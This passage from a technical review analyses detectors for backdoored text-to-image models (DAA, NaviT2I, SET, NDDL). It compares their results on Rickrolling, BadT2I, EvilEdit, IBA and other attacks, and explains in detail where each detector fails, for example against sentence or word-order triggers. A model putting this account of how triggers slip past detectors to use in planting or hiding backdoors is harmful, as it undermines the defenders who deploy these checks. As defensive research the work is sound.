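The left side is the speed at which token i's state changes. On the right, the first term makes the state decay towards zero because γᵢ is negative. Wang and colleagues set γ to −10 for the end marker and −1 for every other token. The second term pulls the state towards the states of tokens with similar maps, with strength c, which they set to 1.

Wᵢⱼ is the similarity of two tokens' maps at that step:

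Wᵢⱼ = (largest distance − distance between i and j) / (largest distance − smallest distance)

The most similar pair of maps in a prompt always gets 1 and the least similar pair gets 0, however similar the maps are overall. DAA-S therefore depends on which maps resemble each other rather than on their overall similarity, which T2IShield measures.

Suppose the prompt has two words, both with a state of 0.8. The end marker's state, x, settles where its decay balances the pull from the words, at 10x = 2W(0.8 − x). If the end marker's map is unlike the words' maps (W = 0.1), x is about 0.02. If the maps are similar (W = 0.9), x is about 0.12, which is closer to the words' states.

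The DAA-S score has the same form as DAA-I's, but uses the changes in the states instead of the changes in the maps. These changes keep their plus or minus signs, so everything between the two ends of the window cancels out:

DAA-S = (gap at the end of the window) − (gap at the start)

where the gap is the end marker's state minus the average of the others. In the example, the gap starts at −0.78 when the maps are unlike and −0.68 when they are similar. If all the states have decayed to zero by the end, the scores are 0.78 and 0.68. DAA-S flags low scores, so the prompt in which the end marker's map resembles the others is the more suspicious one. The real threshold is 0.0015, so real scores must be much smaller than these. The window starts at step 1 and has a length of 5.

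Wang and colleagues also prove that this system is stable. The sum of the squared states, V, changes at the rate

dV/dt = 2 Σ γᵢxᵢ² − 2c Σ Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where the second sum counts each pair once. Every γ is negative and no W is, so V keeps falling until all the states are zero. The proof guarantees that the states don't grow without limit, but it applies equally to clean and triggered prompts and so isn't evidence that DAA-S can separate them. That evidence has to come from experiments.

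### The test on five attacks

Wang and colleagues trained 30 backdoors into Stable Diffusion 1.4, six for each of five attacks. For each attack, they used four backdoors to choose DAA's settings and two to test it. After removing prompts on which the attack had failed, they had 6,500 triggered prompts. They made 6,500 clean prompts by removing the triggers from these, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising different subjects.

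They compared DAA with T2IShield's two tests, FTT and CDA, and with UFID. This table shows the F1 scores.

| Attack | FTT | CDA | UFID | DAA-I | DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.94% | 97.60% | 81.78% | 95.72% | 98.96% |
| VillanDiffusion | 80.00% | 88.02% | 65.71% | 95.16% | 96.51% |
| EvilEdit | 7.75% | 1.71% | 19.67% | 75.26% | 74.82% |
| IBA | 0.71% | 0% | 0% | 56.69% | 66.67% |
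| BadT2I | 22.22% | 0% | 5.19% | 50.00% | 60.47% |
| Average | 41.52% | 37.47% | 34.47% | 74.57% | 79.49% |

The older detectors did well on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion but much worse on the other three attacks. FTT's score for IBA is equivalent to catching one of about 280 triggered prompts with no false alarms. *PEPPER* (2025), a paper on another defence, also reports that EvilEdit doesn't make the attention maps alike, which is consistent with FTT's failure on that attack.

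The comparison gives DAA an advantage because Wang and colleagues chose its thresholds using examples of all five attacks. FTT kept its original threshold of 2.5, CDA was already trained, and UFID's threshold came from clean prompts alone. DAA's lead is much smaller in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

| Attack | FTT | CDA | UFID | DAA-I | DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.98% | 99.57% | 98.32% | 98.14% | 99.80% |
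| VillanDiffusion | 88.91% | 95.80% | 99.36% | 99.20% | 99.49% |
| EvilEdit | 57.06% | 64.45% | 53.13% | 78.07% | 80.19% |
| IBA | 94.12% | 81.46% | 65.59% | 95.11% | 97.54% |
| BadT2I | 59.86% | 50.27% | 70.12% | 60.35% | 61.26% |
| Average | 79.99% | 78.31% | 77.30% | 86.17% | 87.67% |

DAA-S leads FTT by 38 points in average F1 but only 8 points in average AUROC. Most of those 8 points come from EvilEdit and VillanDiffusion. On IBA, FTT ranked most triggered prompts correctly and DAA-S ranked them slightly better, but neither method's threshold suited IBA. Half of the prompts contained triggers, so flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 66.67%. DAA-S scored exactly that on IBA and less on BadT2I.

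The graph adds only 1.5 points to DAA-I's average AUROC. That gain may be slightly overstated, because Wang and colleagues seem to have picked c and the end marker's γ by comparing results on the test prompts. The choice can't have made much difference, since the other values they tried gave averages between 84.78% and 87.49%. A bigger limitation is that each result comes from only two backdoored models, so one unusual trigger could change it a lot.

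A revised version, which a journal accepted in late 2025, adds a sixth attack. Wang and colleagues report an average F1 of 79.27% and an average AUROC of 86.27% across all six attacks. If the results for the original five didn't change, the AUROC for the new attack was about 79%.

They also tested DAA-S with 10 to 200 denoising steps and got nearly the same results. It still scored above 90% when they moved a Rickrolling text encoder into two other base models. Longer prompts were easier to classify, and both versions scored nearly 100% on prompts of more than 60 tokens. The researchers suggest that a trigger needs a stronger effect to override a longer prompt. But the tests of base models and prompt length used only Rickrolling, the attack that DAA-S detects best.

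### Leaving out failed attacks

Triggers don't always work, and Wang and colleagues tested DAA only on prompts where the trigger worked. They kept a triggered prompt if CLIP and BLIP, another image-language model, both rated the generated image as closer to the attacker's target than to the prompt.

This is reasonable if the aim is to stop harmful pictures, since a failed trigger does no harm. But a defender also wants to know whether the model has a backdoor, and a failed trigger is evidence of one too. DAA also decides after about six steps, when nobody can know whether the attack will succeed.

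The filter probably removed few prompts for attacks that nearly always work, but many for BadT2I. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, BadT2I's dog-to-cat swap worked only 40.3% of the time. *REDEditing* (2025) measured success rates of 42.6% for BadT2I and 82% for EvilEdit.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The AUROC for a mixed group of triggered prompts is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by size. Suppose 40% of BadT2I's prompts succeed and DAA-S scores 61.3% on them, while the failed ones look just like clean prompts and score 50%:

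0.4 × 61.3% + 0.6 × 50% = 54.5%

For EvilEdit, whose trigger works on 80% of prompts, the same calculation lowers DAA's AUROC from 80.2% to 74.2%. The true drop is smaller if failed triggers still disturb the attention maps, but no published test of DAA has measured this.

The filter may also discard some attacks that worked. If BadT2I turns a dog into a cat but keeps the bed, the window and the lamp, the picture still matches most of the prompt. CLIP could rate it as closer to the prompt than to "cat", and the filter would remove it. The filter would then keep the prompts where the cat dominates the picture, which may also be those where the trigger affects attention most.

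### Why BadT2I and new attacks remain difficult

Even with failed attacks removed, an AUROC of 61.26% on BadT2I is not far above guessing. All six BadT2I backdoors in the experiment swapped one object for a similar one, such as a tiger for a zebra or a bike for a motorbike. The rest of the prompt still shapes the picture, so there is little reason to expect attention to change unusually slowly. Wang and colleagues found that BadT2I and EvilEdit, which also swaps single objects, had the scores closest to those of clean prompts.

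How well DAA-S detects backdoors also depends on how it compares maps. When Wang and colleagues replaced the Frobenius norm with structural similarity, which compares local patterns, AUROC rose from 61% to 71% on BadT2I and from 80% to 86% on EvilEdit, but fell from 98% to 83% on IBA.

An independent test differed sharply from the original on which attacks are hard to detect. Li and colleagues tested both versions for *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, using 1,000 prompts per attack, half of them with triggers. DAA-S averaged an AUROC of 86.0%, close to the original result, and DAA-I averaged 79.5%. The table compares the two tests of DAA-S.

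| Attack | Original test | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.5% | 82.0% |
| EvilEdit | 80.2% | 76.6% |
| IBA | 97.5% | 78.3% |
| BadT2I | 61.3% | 97.3% |

The backdoor's target may explain the reversal on BadT2I. Li and colleagues say their version isn't tied to particular text, and they added its trigger to randomly chosen captions. That suggests the target was a patch or a style, since an object swap needs a prompt that mentions the object. A defender can't tell from the attack's name alone whether DAA-S will catch it.

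Wang and colleagues also chose DAA's settings using one attack and tested it on all five attacks. DAA-I's results hardly depended on which attack they chose, though BadT2I was always difficult to detect. DAA-S averaged an AUROC of 90.26% with settings from Rickrolling and 90.27% with settings from VillanDiffusion, but it did worse than DAA-I when the settings came from any of the other three attacks.

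AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so these differences must come from the window of steps, the other setting that DAA takes from the training prompts. DAA-S is very sensitive to this window. On the training prompts, its F1 score was 83.46% with a five-step window starting at step 1, but 0.03% when the window started at step 3. Such a low score also suggests that the threshold no longer fit, since flagging every prompt would have scored about 67%. DAA-I's F1 score never fell below 74% except with one very short window.

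When tuned on either Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion alone, DAA-S had a higher average AUROC than the 87.67% it reached when tuned on all five attacks. This can happen because Wang and colleagues chose the window by F1 score rather than AUROC. A defender facing an unknown attack might therefore get better results by tuning DAA-S on one of those two attacks than on all five, but would still have to choose a threshold without knowing how high the new attack's prompts will score.

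## NaviT2I: how much each word changes the network's activity

A backdoor that swaps one object for another may barely change the U-Net's attention maps. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation*, presented at ICCV in October 2025, introduced NaviT2I, which measures activity throughout the network instead. NaviT2I replaces one word of the prompt at a time with padding, the filler that the text encoder adds to short prompts, then runs the first denoising step and records how much the network's activity changes. If replacing one word changes the activity far more than replacing any of the others, that word is probably a trigger.

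The defender needs white-box access and some clean prompts, but doesn't need to know anything about the attack.

### Masking a word in four backdoored models

The design of NaviT2I began with neuron coverage, a rough measure from software testing. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set level. If masking a word lowers coverage from 30% to 26%, the word changes the network's state by 4 percentage points.

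They computed this change at every denoising step, over 500 samples, for models with Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and EvilEdit backdoors. They compared three cases:

- masking the trigger in a triggered prompt, or one of its tokens if it has several;
- masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt;
- masking an ordinary word in a clean prompt.

In all four models, masking the trigger changed coverage much more than masking an ordinary word in a clean prompt. The difference was largest in the first few steps, so the designers call the effect early-step activation variation. The difference was smaller for BadT2I and EvilEdit than for the other two attacks.

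The best test of trigger dominance is to mask an ordinary word in a prompt that contains the trigger. With Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, this changed almost nothing in the network's state, so once the trigger is present, it barely matters whether the prompt mentions boats or a lake. With BadT2I and EvilEdit, masking an ordinary word did change the state, so trigger dominance fails for these attacks. This helps explain why UFID and T2IShield detect them poorly.

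These are differences between averages, and neuron coverage is too crude to classify single prompts. Scoring each prompt by the largest change in coverage from masking any one of its words gave an average AUROC of 71% over eight backdoors. Scoring by coverage without masking gave 54%, close to guessing. NaviT2I therefore uses a finer measure of activity, described below, which raised the average to 96%.

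### Why NaviT2I uses the first denoising step

The designers justify measuring early with a theorem about how much the prompt can affect the noise prediction:

‖ε(xₜ, t, c) − ε(xₜ, t, c′)‖ ≤ O((1/α) · exp(−1/(2σₜ²)))

Here c and c′ are two prompts, xₜ is the same noisy picture for both, and σₜ is the strength of the noise at step t. The O means the bound holds up to a constant factor. As the noise fades, the exponential shrinks quickly, from 0.61 when σₜ is 1 to 0.14 when σₜ is 0.5 and 0.000004 when σₜ is 0.2.

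The theorem assumes that the training set is finite and that the network has learned the best possible noise prediction for it. It also assumes that, given any prompt, every image in the set has a probability between α and 1 − α, where α is greater than zero, so no prompt rules out any image.

Under these assumptions, the network's best guess at the finished picture is a weighted average of the training images. The weight of image x is proportional to

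q(x | c) · exp(−‖xₜ − x‖² / (2σₜ²))

The first factor is the probability of the image given the prompt. The second depends only on how close the image is to the noisy picture.

Suppose there are only two training images, a dog and a cat. A prompt for a dog gives the dog image a probability of 90%, and a prompt for a cat gives it 10%. The noisy picture's squared distance to the dog is 1 less than its squared distance to the cat. When σₜ is 10, this difference multiplies the dog's weight relative to the cat's by only 1.005, so the dog's share stays at about 90% or 10%, depending on the prompt. When σₜ is 0.2, the same difference multiplies the relative weight by about 268,000, so the dog's share is above 99.99% even if the prompt asks for a cat.

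The theorem shows that the prompt can't matter much late in generation, but it doesn't prove that the first step is the best one to measure, because an upper bound can be large at a step where the true difference is small. The theorem also concerns the network's final output rather than the activity inside it, and it applies to any two prompts, with or without a trigger. The bound is also weak for a large training set. The probabilities of all the images add up to 1, so with a billion images α is at most one billionth, and 1/α is at least a billion.

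Experiments provide better support. The designers gave backdoored models a triggered prompt for part of a 50-step generation and the same prompt without the trigger for the rest. Whichever prompt came first determined whether the target appeared, even when it was used for fewer steps. *eDiff-I* (2022), which introduced an image generator of that name, had already found that switching prompts in the last 7% of denoising left the picture unchanged.

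*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* measured the prompt's effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by removing it partway through generation. Images made without the prompt for the last 20 of 50 steps had a CLIP similarity of 0.996 to the normal ones. The similarity was 0.838 when the prompt was missing for the last 40 steps, so the first 10 steps carry most of the prompt's influence but not all of it. PixArt-Alpha, a transformer-based generator, was more sensitive, and its similarity fell to 0.935 when the prompt was missing for the last 20 steps.

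NaviT2I's AUROC also declined when the measurement came from later steps. This may not be true of other measurements. For example, the detector in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* did worst in the first 15 steps.

### Measuring the change in each layer

NaviT2I runs the first step once with the full prompt c and once with each masked prompt cₖ, in which padding replaces the k-th word. It uses the same starting noise every time, so any difference comes from the masked word. It skips stopwords such as "a" and "the", because a trigger that common would often activate the backdoor by accident.

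For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the change is the average absolute difference between the two outputs:

δ = (1 / (N · d)) · Σ |A(c) − A(cₖ)|

A is the layer's output, with N rows of d numbers each, and the sum covers all of them. Linear layers include those that compute the queries, keys and values for attention.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters all over the picture. Its output is a stack of D grids, called channels. NaviT2I first averages each channel over its whole grid, which gives one number a per channel, and then computes

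δ = (1 / D) · Σ |a(c) − a(cₖ)|

This average can hide local changes. If masking a word raises a channel by 0.4 in one half of the picture and lowers it by 0.4 in the other, the changes cancel and δ is zero. In a linear layer, the same changes would give a δ of 0.4, because the formula takes absolute values before averaging.

NaviT2I adds up δ over all the layers to get the total change for the word. In a test on three backdoors, the type of layer made little difference. Average AUROC was 94.0% with attention layers alone, 93.5% with convolutional layers alone and 94.1% with all layers. But using only the first part of the U-Net lowered AUROC for BadT2I from 97% to 76%.

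### From activity to a suspicion score

Important words change the network's activity even in a clean prompt. Masking "dog" in a prompt about a dog removes the subject of the picture, while masking "brown" removes only a detail. NaviT2I corrects for this by dividing each word's total change by the change in the encoded text:

Vₖ = (total activity change) / ‖T(c) − T(cₖ)‖

T is the text encoder's output, so a word gets a high V if it affects the image network more than expected from its effect on the encoded text.

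Rickrolling, which puts its backdoor in the text encoder, was one of the easiest attacks for NaviT2I to detect. This correction should make such backdoors harder to detect, because masking the trigger also changes the encoded text a great deal, which makes the divisor larger.

The suspicion score compares the highest V in the prompt with a typical one:

score = max(V) / mean(V′)

V′ contains only the values below the 75th percentile, which keeps likely triggers out of the average. Averaging all the values instead lowered AUROC by only 0.3 points.

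The table gives a worked example for the prompt "kitty a brown dog on the bed by a window", in which "kitty" is VillanDiffusion's trigger word. All the numbers are invented.

| Masked word | Activity change | Change in encoded text | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitty | 9.0 | 10 | 0.90 |
| brown | 0.8 | 8 | 0.10 |
| dog | 1.8 | 12 | 0.15 |
| bed | 1.1 | 10 | 0.11 |
| window | 1.2 | 10 | 0.12 |

The 75th percentile is 0.15, so V′ contains 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, which average 0.11. The score is 0.90 / 0.11 ≈ 8.2.

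Without "kitty", the other words have more influence. Suppose their activity changes are 1.6, 3.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and the changes in the encoded text stay the same. V is then 0.20 for "brown", 0.30 for "dog", 0.24 for "bed" and 0.22 for "window", and the score is 0.30 / 0.22 ≈ 1.4. Without the correction for meaning, "dog" would stand out more, with a score of 1.7.

### A threshold from clean prompts

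NaviT2I sets its threshold by scoring clean prompts and fitting a bell curve to the results:

threshold = μ + 1.2 · s

where μ is the average clean score and s is the standard deviation. If μ is 1.5 and s is 0.5 in the invented example, the threshold is 2.1, so NaviT2I flags the prompt with "kitty" and accepts the one without it.

With a multiplier of 1.2, 11.5% of clean prompts would be falsely flagged even if their scores followed the bell curve exactly. The rate can be higher in practice. For Rickrolling's whole-prompt backdoor, accuracy was only 91.2% despite an AUROC of 99.9%. Raising the multiplier to 1.5 increased accuracy to 93.5%, so most of the mistakes at 1.2 must have been false alarms, which affected about 17% of clean prompts. *TokenScanner* later measured a false alarm rate of 26% on popular LoRA add-ons from public sharing sites.

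A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the subtler triggers. Raising the multiplier from 1.2 to 1.5 lowered accuracy on EvilEdit from 71.7% to 66.8%. The designers chose 1.2 because it gave the best average accuracy across the attacks they tested, so the threshold isn't completely independent of those attacks. But the choice had little effect on average accuracy, which was 89% with a multiplier of 1.2 and 88% with 1.5. The published average for 1.5 is 77%, which doesn't match the eight results it is based on.

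### Results on eight backdoors

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and captions from MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs with descriptions. It used 500 triggered and 500 clean prompts for each backdoor. The table shows AUROC for NaviT2I, T2IShield's two tests (FTT and CDA) and UFID.

| Attack and trigger | Target | FTT | CDA | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, look-alike letter | Whole image | 95.4% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
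| Rickrolling, look-alike letter | Style | 50.3% | 80.2% | 69.1% | 99.8% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 51.2% | 62.1% | 47.6% | 97.0% |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | Patch | 48.7% | 70.7% | 62.4% | 89.7% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | Whole image | 84.8% | 92.6% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | Whole image | 85.0% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Personalization, "* car" | Chow chow dog | 63.0% | 68.5% | 64.0% | 99.8% |
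| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | Zebra for cat | 51.2% | 57.8% | 42.7% | 85.5% |
| Average | | 66.2% | 78.0% | 69.3% | 96.3% |

NaviT2I's average is 18 points higher than that of CDA, the best earlier detector, and its accuracy is 22 points higher (89.3% against 67.6%). Nearly all of the improvement comes from backdoors that change only part of the image or its style. When the backdoor replaces the whole image, at least one earlier detector already scores above 95%.

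NaviT2I was least accurate on EvilEdit, at 71.7%. In the EvilEdit example, the prompt "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, and removing "beautiful" produces a cat again. Removing that word may change the network's activity about as much as removing an important noun from a clean prompt, so the trigger doesn't stand out. The EvilEdit and Personalization results leave out prompts on which the trigger failed, as DAA's tests did.

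The designers also tested NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using captions from a different photo collection for most of the attacks. AUROC averaged 97.0%, and accuracy averaged 88.3% with the threshold from the main test. A threshold can therefore carry over to a different model and set of prompts, at least when both sets are short photo captions.

### The cost of a check

For a prompt with K words other than stopwords, NaviT2I runs the U-Net K + 1 times, once for the full prompt and once for each masked version. MS-COCO captions have about six such words, so a check takes about seven runs. That is 14% of the computation for a 50-step generation, or 7% for a 100-step one.

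On an RTX 3090 graphics card, NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds on average to check a prompt, compared with 7.4 seconds for T2IShield and 33 seconds for UFID. The comparison is a little unfair to T2IShield, which spends nearly all of its 7.4 seconds generating the picture, and the user wants that picture anyway if the prompt is clean. NaviT2I's advantage is that it can stop a triggered prompt before the model produces anything.

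The amount of computation also grows with the length of the prompt. With 30 words to mask, a check would take 31 runs, or 62% of a 50-step generation. DAA needs only five or six steps regardless of prompt length, and generation can continue from there if the prompt looks clean.

### A generator without a U-Net

NaviT2I measures the output of ordinary layers, so it can also check generators that use a transformer instead of a U-Net. In tests on two Rickrolling backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3.5, its AUROC was 99.9% when the trigger replaced the whole prompt, but only 82.8% when the trigger changed the style. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, its AUROC for the style backdoor was 99.8%. UFID performed close to chance on both backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3.5, and T2IShield couldn't run because it needs a U-Net's attention maps.

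The lower result for the style backdoor could come from the different network or from how the attack works on it. Two backdoors from a single attack aren't enough to tell which, though *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* later reported a similar AUROC of 82.5% in a test of Rickrolling on the same generator.

### When no single word stands out

NaviT2I's AUROC for BadT2I was 97.0% when the trigger was an invisible character and 89.7% when it was the sentence "I like this photo." The target was a patch in both cases, so the trigger probably explains much of the difference.

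If the trigger is a single token, masking it removes the backdoor's entire effect, so it gets a very high V. If the trigger is a sentence, masking "like" leaves "photo" and the other words in place, and these may still partly activate the backdoor, so each word would account for only part of the effect. Suppose the trigger comes before "a brown dog on the bed by a window", where the ordinary words have the same V as in the clean example. A single-token trigger with a V of 0.90 would give a score of 4.1. If the trigger is a sentence in which "like" and "photo" have a V of 0.45 each, the score is 0.45 / 0.24 ≈ 1.9, which is below the threshold of 2.1.

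A long trigger can also raise the average that NaviT2I compares the highest value with. The 75th-percentile cutoff excludes only about a quarter of the words, so if the trigger makes up half the prompt, some trigger words remain in V′. The score then moves towards 1 even though every trigger word has a high V.

The designers argue that triggers with several tokens are still detectable, because attackers usually want the backdoor to activate only when all the tokens are present, so masking any one of them would switch it off. This fits the 99.9% AUROC for "mignneko", which the encoder splits into two tokens. But *TokenScanner* found that parts of some triggers still work on their own, so the argument doesn't hold for every backdoor. The BadT2I sentence backdoor also activated on 7% of clean prompts. NaviT2I may have given those prompts high scores, which would count as false positives and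 could explain part of the lower AUROC.

A defender can also use V to find the trigger, which is probably the word with the highest value. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* found that NaviT2I identified every trigger token in 96.8% of prompts with a single-token trigger but only 81.5% of those with a sentence trigger.

IBA's word-order trigger is even harder for NaviT2I to detect. Masking a noun may leave the sentence structure intact, in which case the backdoor stays active and the noun gets an ordinary V. Much of that structure depends on small words such as "at" and "on", which NaviT2I skips as stopwords. Li and colleagues tested NaviT2I on IBA for *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* and measured an AUROC of 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

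## SET and NDDL: measuring departures from clean behaviour

NaviT2I, like T2IShield and DAA, looks for one particular kind of anomaly, and a backdoor that doesn't cause it gets past.

SET and NDDL, two detectors from 2026, record how the suspect model behaves on clean prompts and flag any prompt that makes it behave differently, whatever the difference is. This is called one-class learning because the detectors have examples of clean prompts but none of triggered ones.

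SET, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturbs the model's attention and measures the reaction. NDDL (Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning), from *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, tries to predict each denoising step from the one before, without disturbing the model. Both need white-box access. Both also depend on what their designers chose to record, so a backdoor that left all of those measurements normal would go undetected.

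### SET: scaling the attention scores

SET multiplies the cross-attention scores, S, by a scale λ before the softmax turns them into weights on the tokens' values, V:

response at scale λ = softmax(λS) V

A scale of 1 gives the normal response. The table shows how other scales affect a position with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens.

| Scale | Scaled scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 40%, 33%, 27% |
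| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 7 | 14, 7, 0 | 99.9%, 0.1%, 0.0% |

A small scale evens out the attention, and a large one concentrates nearly all of it on the leading token. SET uses scales of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20.

For each scale, SET measures the response shift, the average squared difference between the scaled and normal responses. If a position's normal response is (0.5, 0.2) and its scaled response is (0.3, 0.4), each number has moved by 0.2 and the shift is 0.04. SET averages this over all positions in each cross-attention layer that works on a 16 by 16 grid, at each of the first five denoising steps. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has five such layers, so each prompt yields 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 numbers, one for each combination of scale, step and layer.

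SET also scales the scores in the self-attention layers, where positions in the image exchange information. This spreads the disturbance across the image, but the 125 numbers come only from cross-attention.

Because the response includes V, SET can detect a trigger that works through the values and leaves the attention maps looking normal. T2IShield and DAA, which examine only the maps, can't do this directly. However, SET needs more computation. It does five scaled runs and one normal run of five steps each, which means calling the U-Net 30 times, compared with about seven for NaviT2I on a short caption.

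### A sphere around 1,000 clean prompts

SET has to learn which combinations of the 125 numbers are normal. It runs 1,000 clean prompts through the suspect model and rescales each number using its average and standard deviation over those prompts. A small neural network, the encoder, then condenses the rescaled numbers into a short vector z.

The centre of the clean region, c, is the average of these vectors. SET drops the few prompts farthest from it, recomputes the average and keeps it fixed from then on. It then trains the encoder and a radius R together to minimise

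R² + (1 / (ν · N)) · Σ max(0, ‖z − c‖² − R²)

where N is the number of clean prompts and ν is the share of them that may lie outside. The first term shrinks the sphere. The second adds a penalty for each prompt left outside, in proportion to how far out it is.

Suppose ν is 5% and N is 1,000, so ν · N is 50. Raising R² by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the first term and lowers the second by 0.01/50 for every prompt outside the sphere. Enlarging the sphere therefore reduces the total when 80 prompts are outside but increases it when 20 are, and the two effects balance at 50. This means SET doesn't need a hand-set threshold, though someone still has to choose ν.

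A new prompt goes through the same procedure. SET flags it if its squared distance from the centre is more than R².

### A theorem that assumes the difference

Li and colleagues support SET with a theorem about one layer at one denoising step. For a group of prompts, let D(λ) be the average response shift at scale λ. When λ is close to 1,

D(λ) ≈ Γ · (λ − 1)²

where Γ is the group's sensitivity to scaling. If Γ differs between clean and triggered prompts, their average shifts differ at every scale close enough to 1, apart from 1 itself.

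The proof is sound but establishes little about backdoors, because it assumes the difference in Γ and doesn't show that a trigger must change the sensitivity. Two groups of clean prompts, such as portraits and landscapes, could satisfy the same assumption. The theorem also concerns averages, and groups with different averages can still overlap so much that single prompts are hard to classify.

The other problem is the distance from 1. Their appendix works out the case of two tokens with scores a and b, weights p₁ and p₂, and values v₁ and v₂. The response then changes with the scale at a rate of

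p₁ · p₂ · (a − b) · (v₁ − v₂)

and Γ is the square of this rate at a scale of 1. The next table applies the formula to two invented cases, one where the tokens' scores are close and one where the first token dominates. The values differ by 1 in both.

| Score gap (a − b) | Γ | Shift at 0.2, predicted | Shift at 0.2, actual | Shift at 20, predicted | Shift at 20, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
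| 1 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 14 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.069 | 0.4 | 0.00004 |

Near a scale of 1, the prompt with closely matched tokens is 35 times as sensitive as the prompt with a dominant token. But at a scale of 0.2, the prompt with the dominant token shifts about twice as much as the other. At a scale of 20, the predicted shift of 14 is impossible, because a blend of two values that differ by 1 can't move by more than 1.

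SET uses no scale between 0.3 and 7, so the theorem doesn't cover any of its measurements. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and present the large and small scales only as a practical way to strengthen the difference.

The theorem leaves open whether triggered prompts shift more or less than clean ones, which is a reason to measure distance in every direction. In the experiments on IBA, the AUROC was 5.5% for CDA, one of T2IShield's two tests, and 13.7% for UFID. Both detectors therefore separated triggered prompts from clean ones rather well, but scored the triggered prompts as less suspicious.

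### Good ranking, but a misplaced boundary

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1,000 prompts per attack, half of them with triggers. The table compares SET with whichever earlier detector did best on each attack.

| Attack | SET, AUROC | Best earlier AUROC | SET, accuracy | Best earlier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.6% | 99.9% (three detectors) | 97.9% | 98.4% (CDA) |
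| VillanDiffusion | 99.6% | 99.9% (UFID) | 96.9% | 99.8% (UFID) |
| BadT2I | 99.9% | 99.9% (NaviT2I) | 99.3% | 98.0% (DAA-S) |
| EvilEdit | 83.4% | 79.1% (DAA-I) | 65.1% | 73.1% (DAA-I) |
| IBA | 92.9% | 78.3% (DAA-S) | 64.9% | 52.1% (NaviT2I) |
| Average | 95.1% | 86.0% (DAA-S) | 84.8% | 78.3% (DAA-S) |

On the first three attacks, NaviT2I's AUROC was within 0.3 points of SET's, but its accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower. The most accurate earlier detector was different for each of these attacks, but SET came close to or beat its accuracy every time, which matters to a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect. SET's clearest gain was on IBA, where its AUROC was almost 15 points higher than the next-best detector's.

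The accuracy figures are much less encouraging. SET scored 64.9% on IBA, where guessing would score 50%. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 92.9% would allow about 85% accuracy with the best possible boundary, so SET's sphere was evidently the wrong size for this attack.

The sphere was probably too large. SET's accuracy on Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I means it flagged at most about 6% of the clean prompts. If the same limit held for IBA, SET caught only 30% to 36% of the triggered prompts. The same reasoning gives nearly the same range for EvilEdit. Most of the triggered prompts in these two attacks were farther from the centre than most clean ones, but not far enough to fall outside the sphere.

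The EvilEdit test was also flawed because its triggered prompts all came from captions that mentioned a cat, while its clean prompts were random captions. Part of the 83.4% could therefore reflect a difference between prompts about cats and other prompts.

A similar problem may affect IBA, whose triggered prompts share a sentence form that many ordinary captions don't have. Running the same prompts through a model without a backdoor would show how much of the difference comes from the wording, but Li and colleagues don't report this test.

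### How much depends on SET's settings

Li and colleagues also changed SET's settings one at a time. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the five attacks.

| Change | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| 600 clean prompts instead of 1,000 | 37.8% |
| 800 clean prompts | 61.8% |
| 1,200 clean prompts | 44.5% |
| 1,500 clean prompts | 70.1% |
| No scaling of self-attention | 33.8% |
| Only scales below 1 | 34.3% |
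| Only scales above 1 | 77.6% |
| Layers from every stage of the U-Net | 64.7% |
| Attention weights measured without V | 37.5% |

Some of these drops make sense, since scales above and below 1 test different things and leaving out V discards what each token contributes to the picture. SET also did badly, at 45.7%, when the scale multiplied the attention weights after the softmax. That only multiplies the response by λ and doesn't change how attention is divided among the tokens.

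The results for the number of clean prompts are much harder to explain. Adding 200 prompts to the default 1,000 took detection from excellent to slightly worse than guessing, and adding another 300 recovered half of the lost performance. Li and colleagues suggest that extra prompts can enlarge the clean region, but a larger region can't by itself lower AUROC, which depends only on how prompts rank by distance from the centre.

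The encoder's training may be unstable. Its loss would be lowest if the encoder placed every prompt at the centre, but then the distances would carry no information. Training has to stop short of that, and small changes might affect where it stops. Repeating the training from different random starting points would test this, but the published results don't include repeated runs.

The choice of denoising steps mattered just as much. SET's AUROC ranged from 14.3% to 68.3% with the four other choices that Li and colleagues tried. At 14.3%, triggered prompts were usually closer to the clean centre than clean prompts were, whereas one-class learning relies on triggered prompts being farther away.

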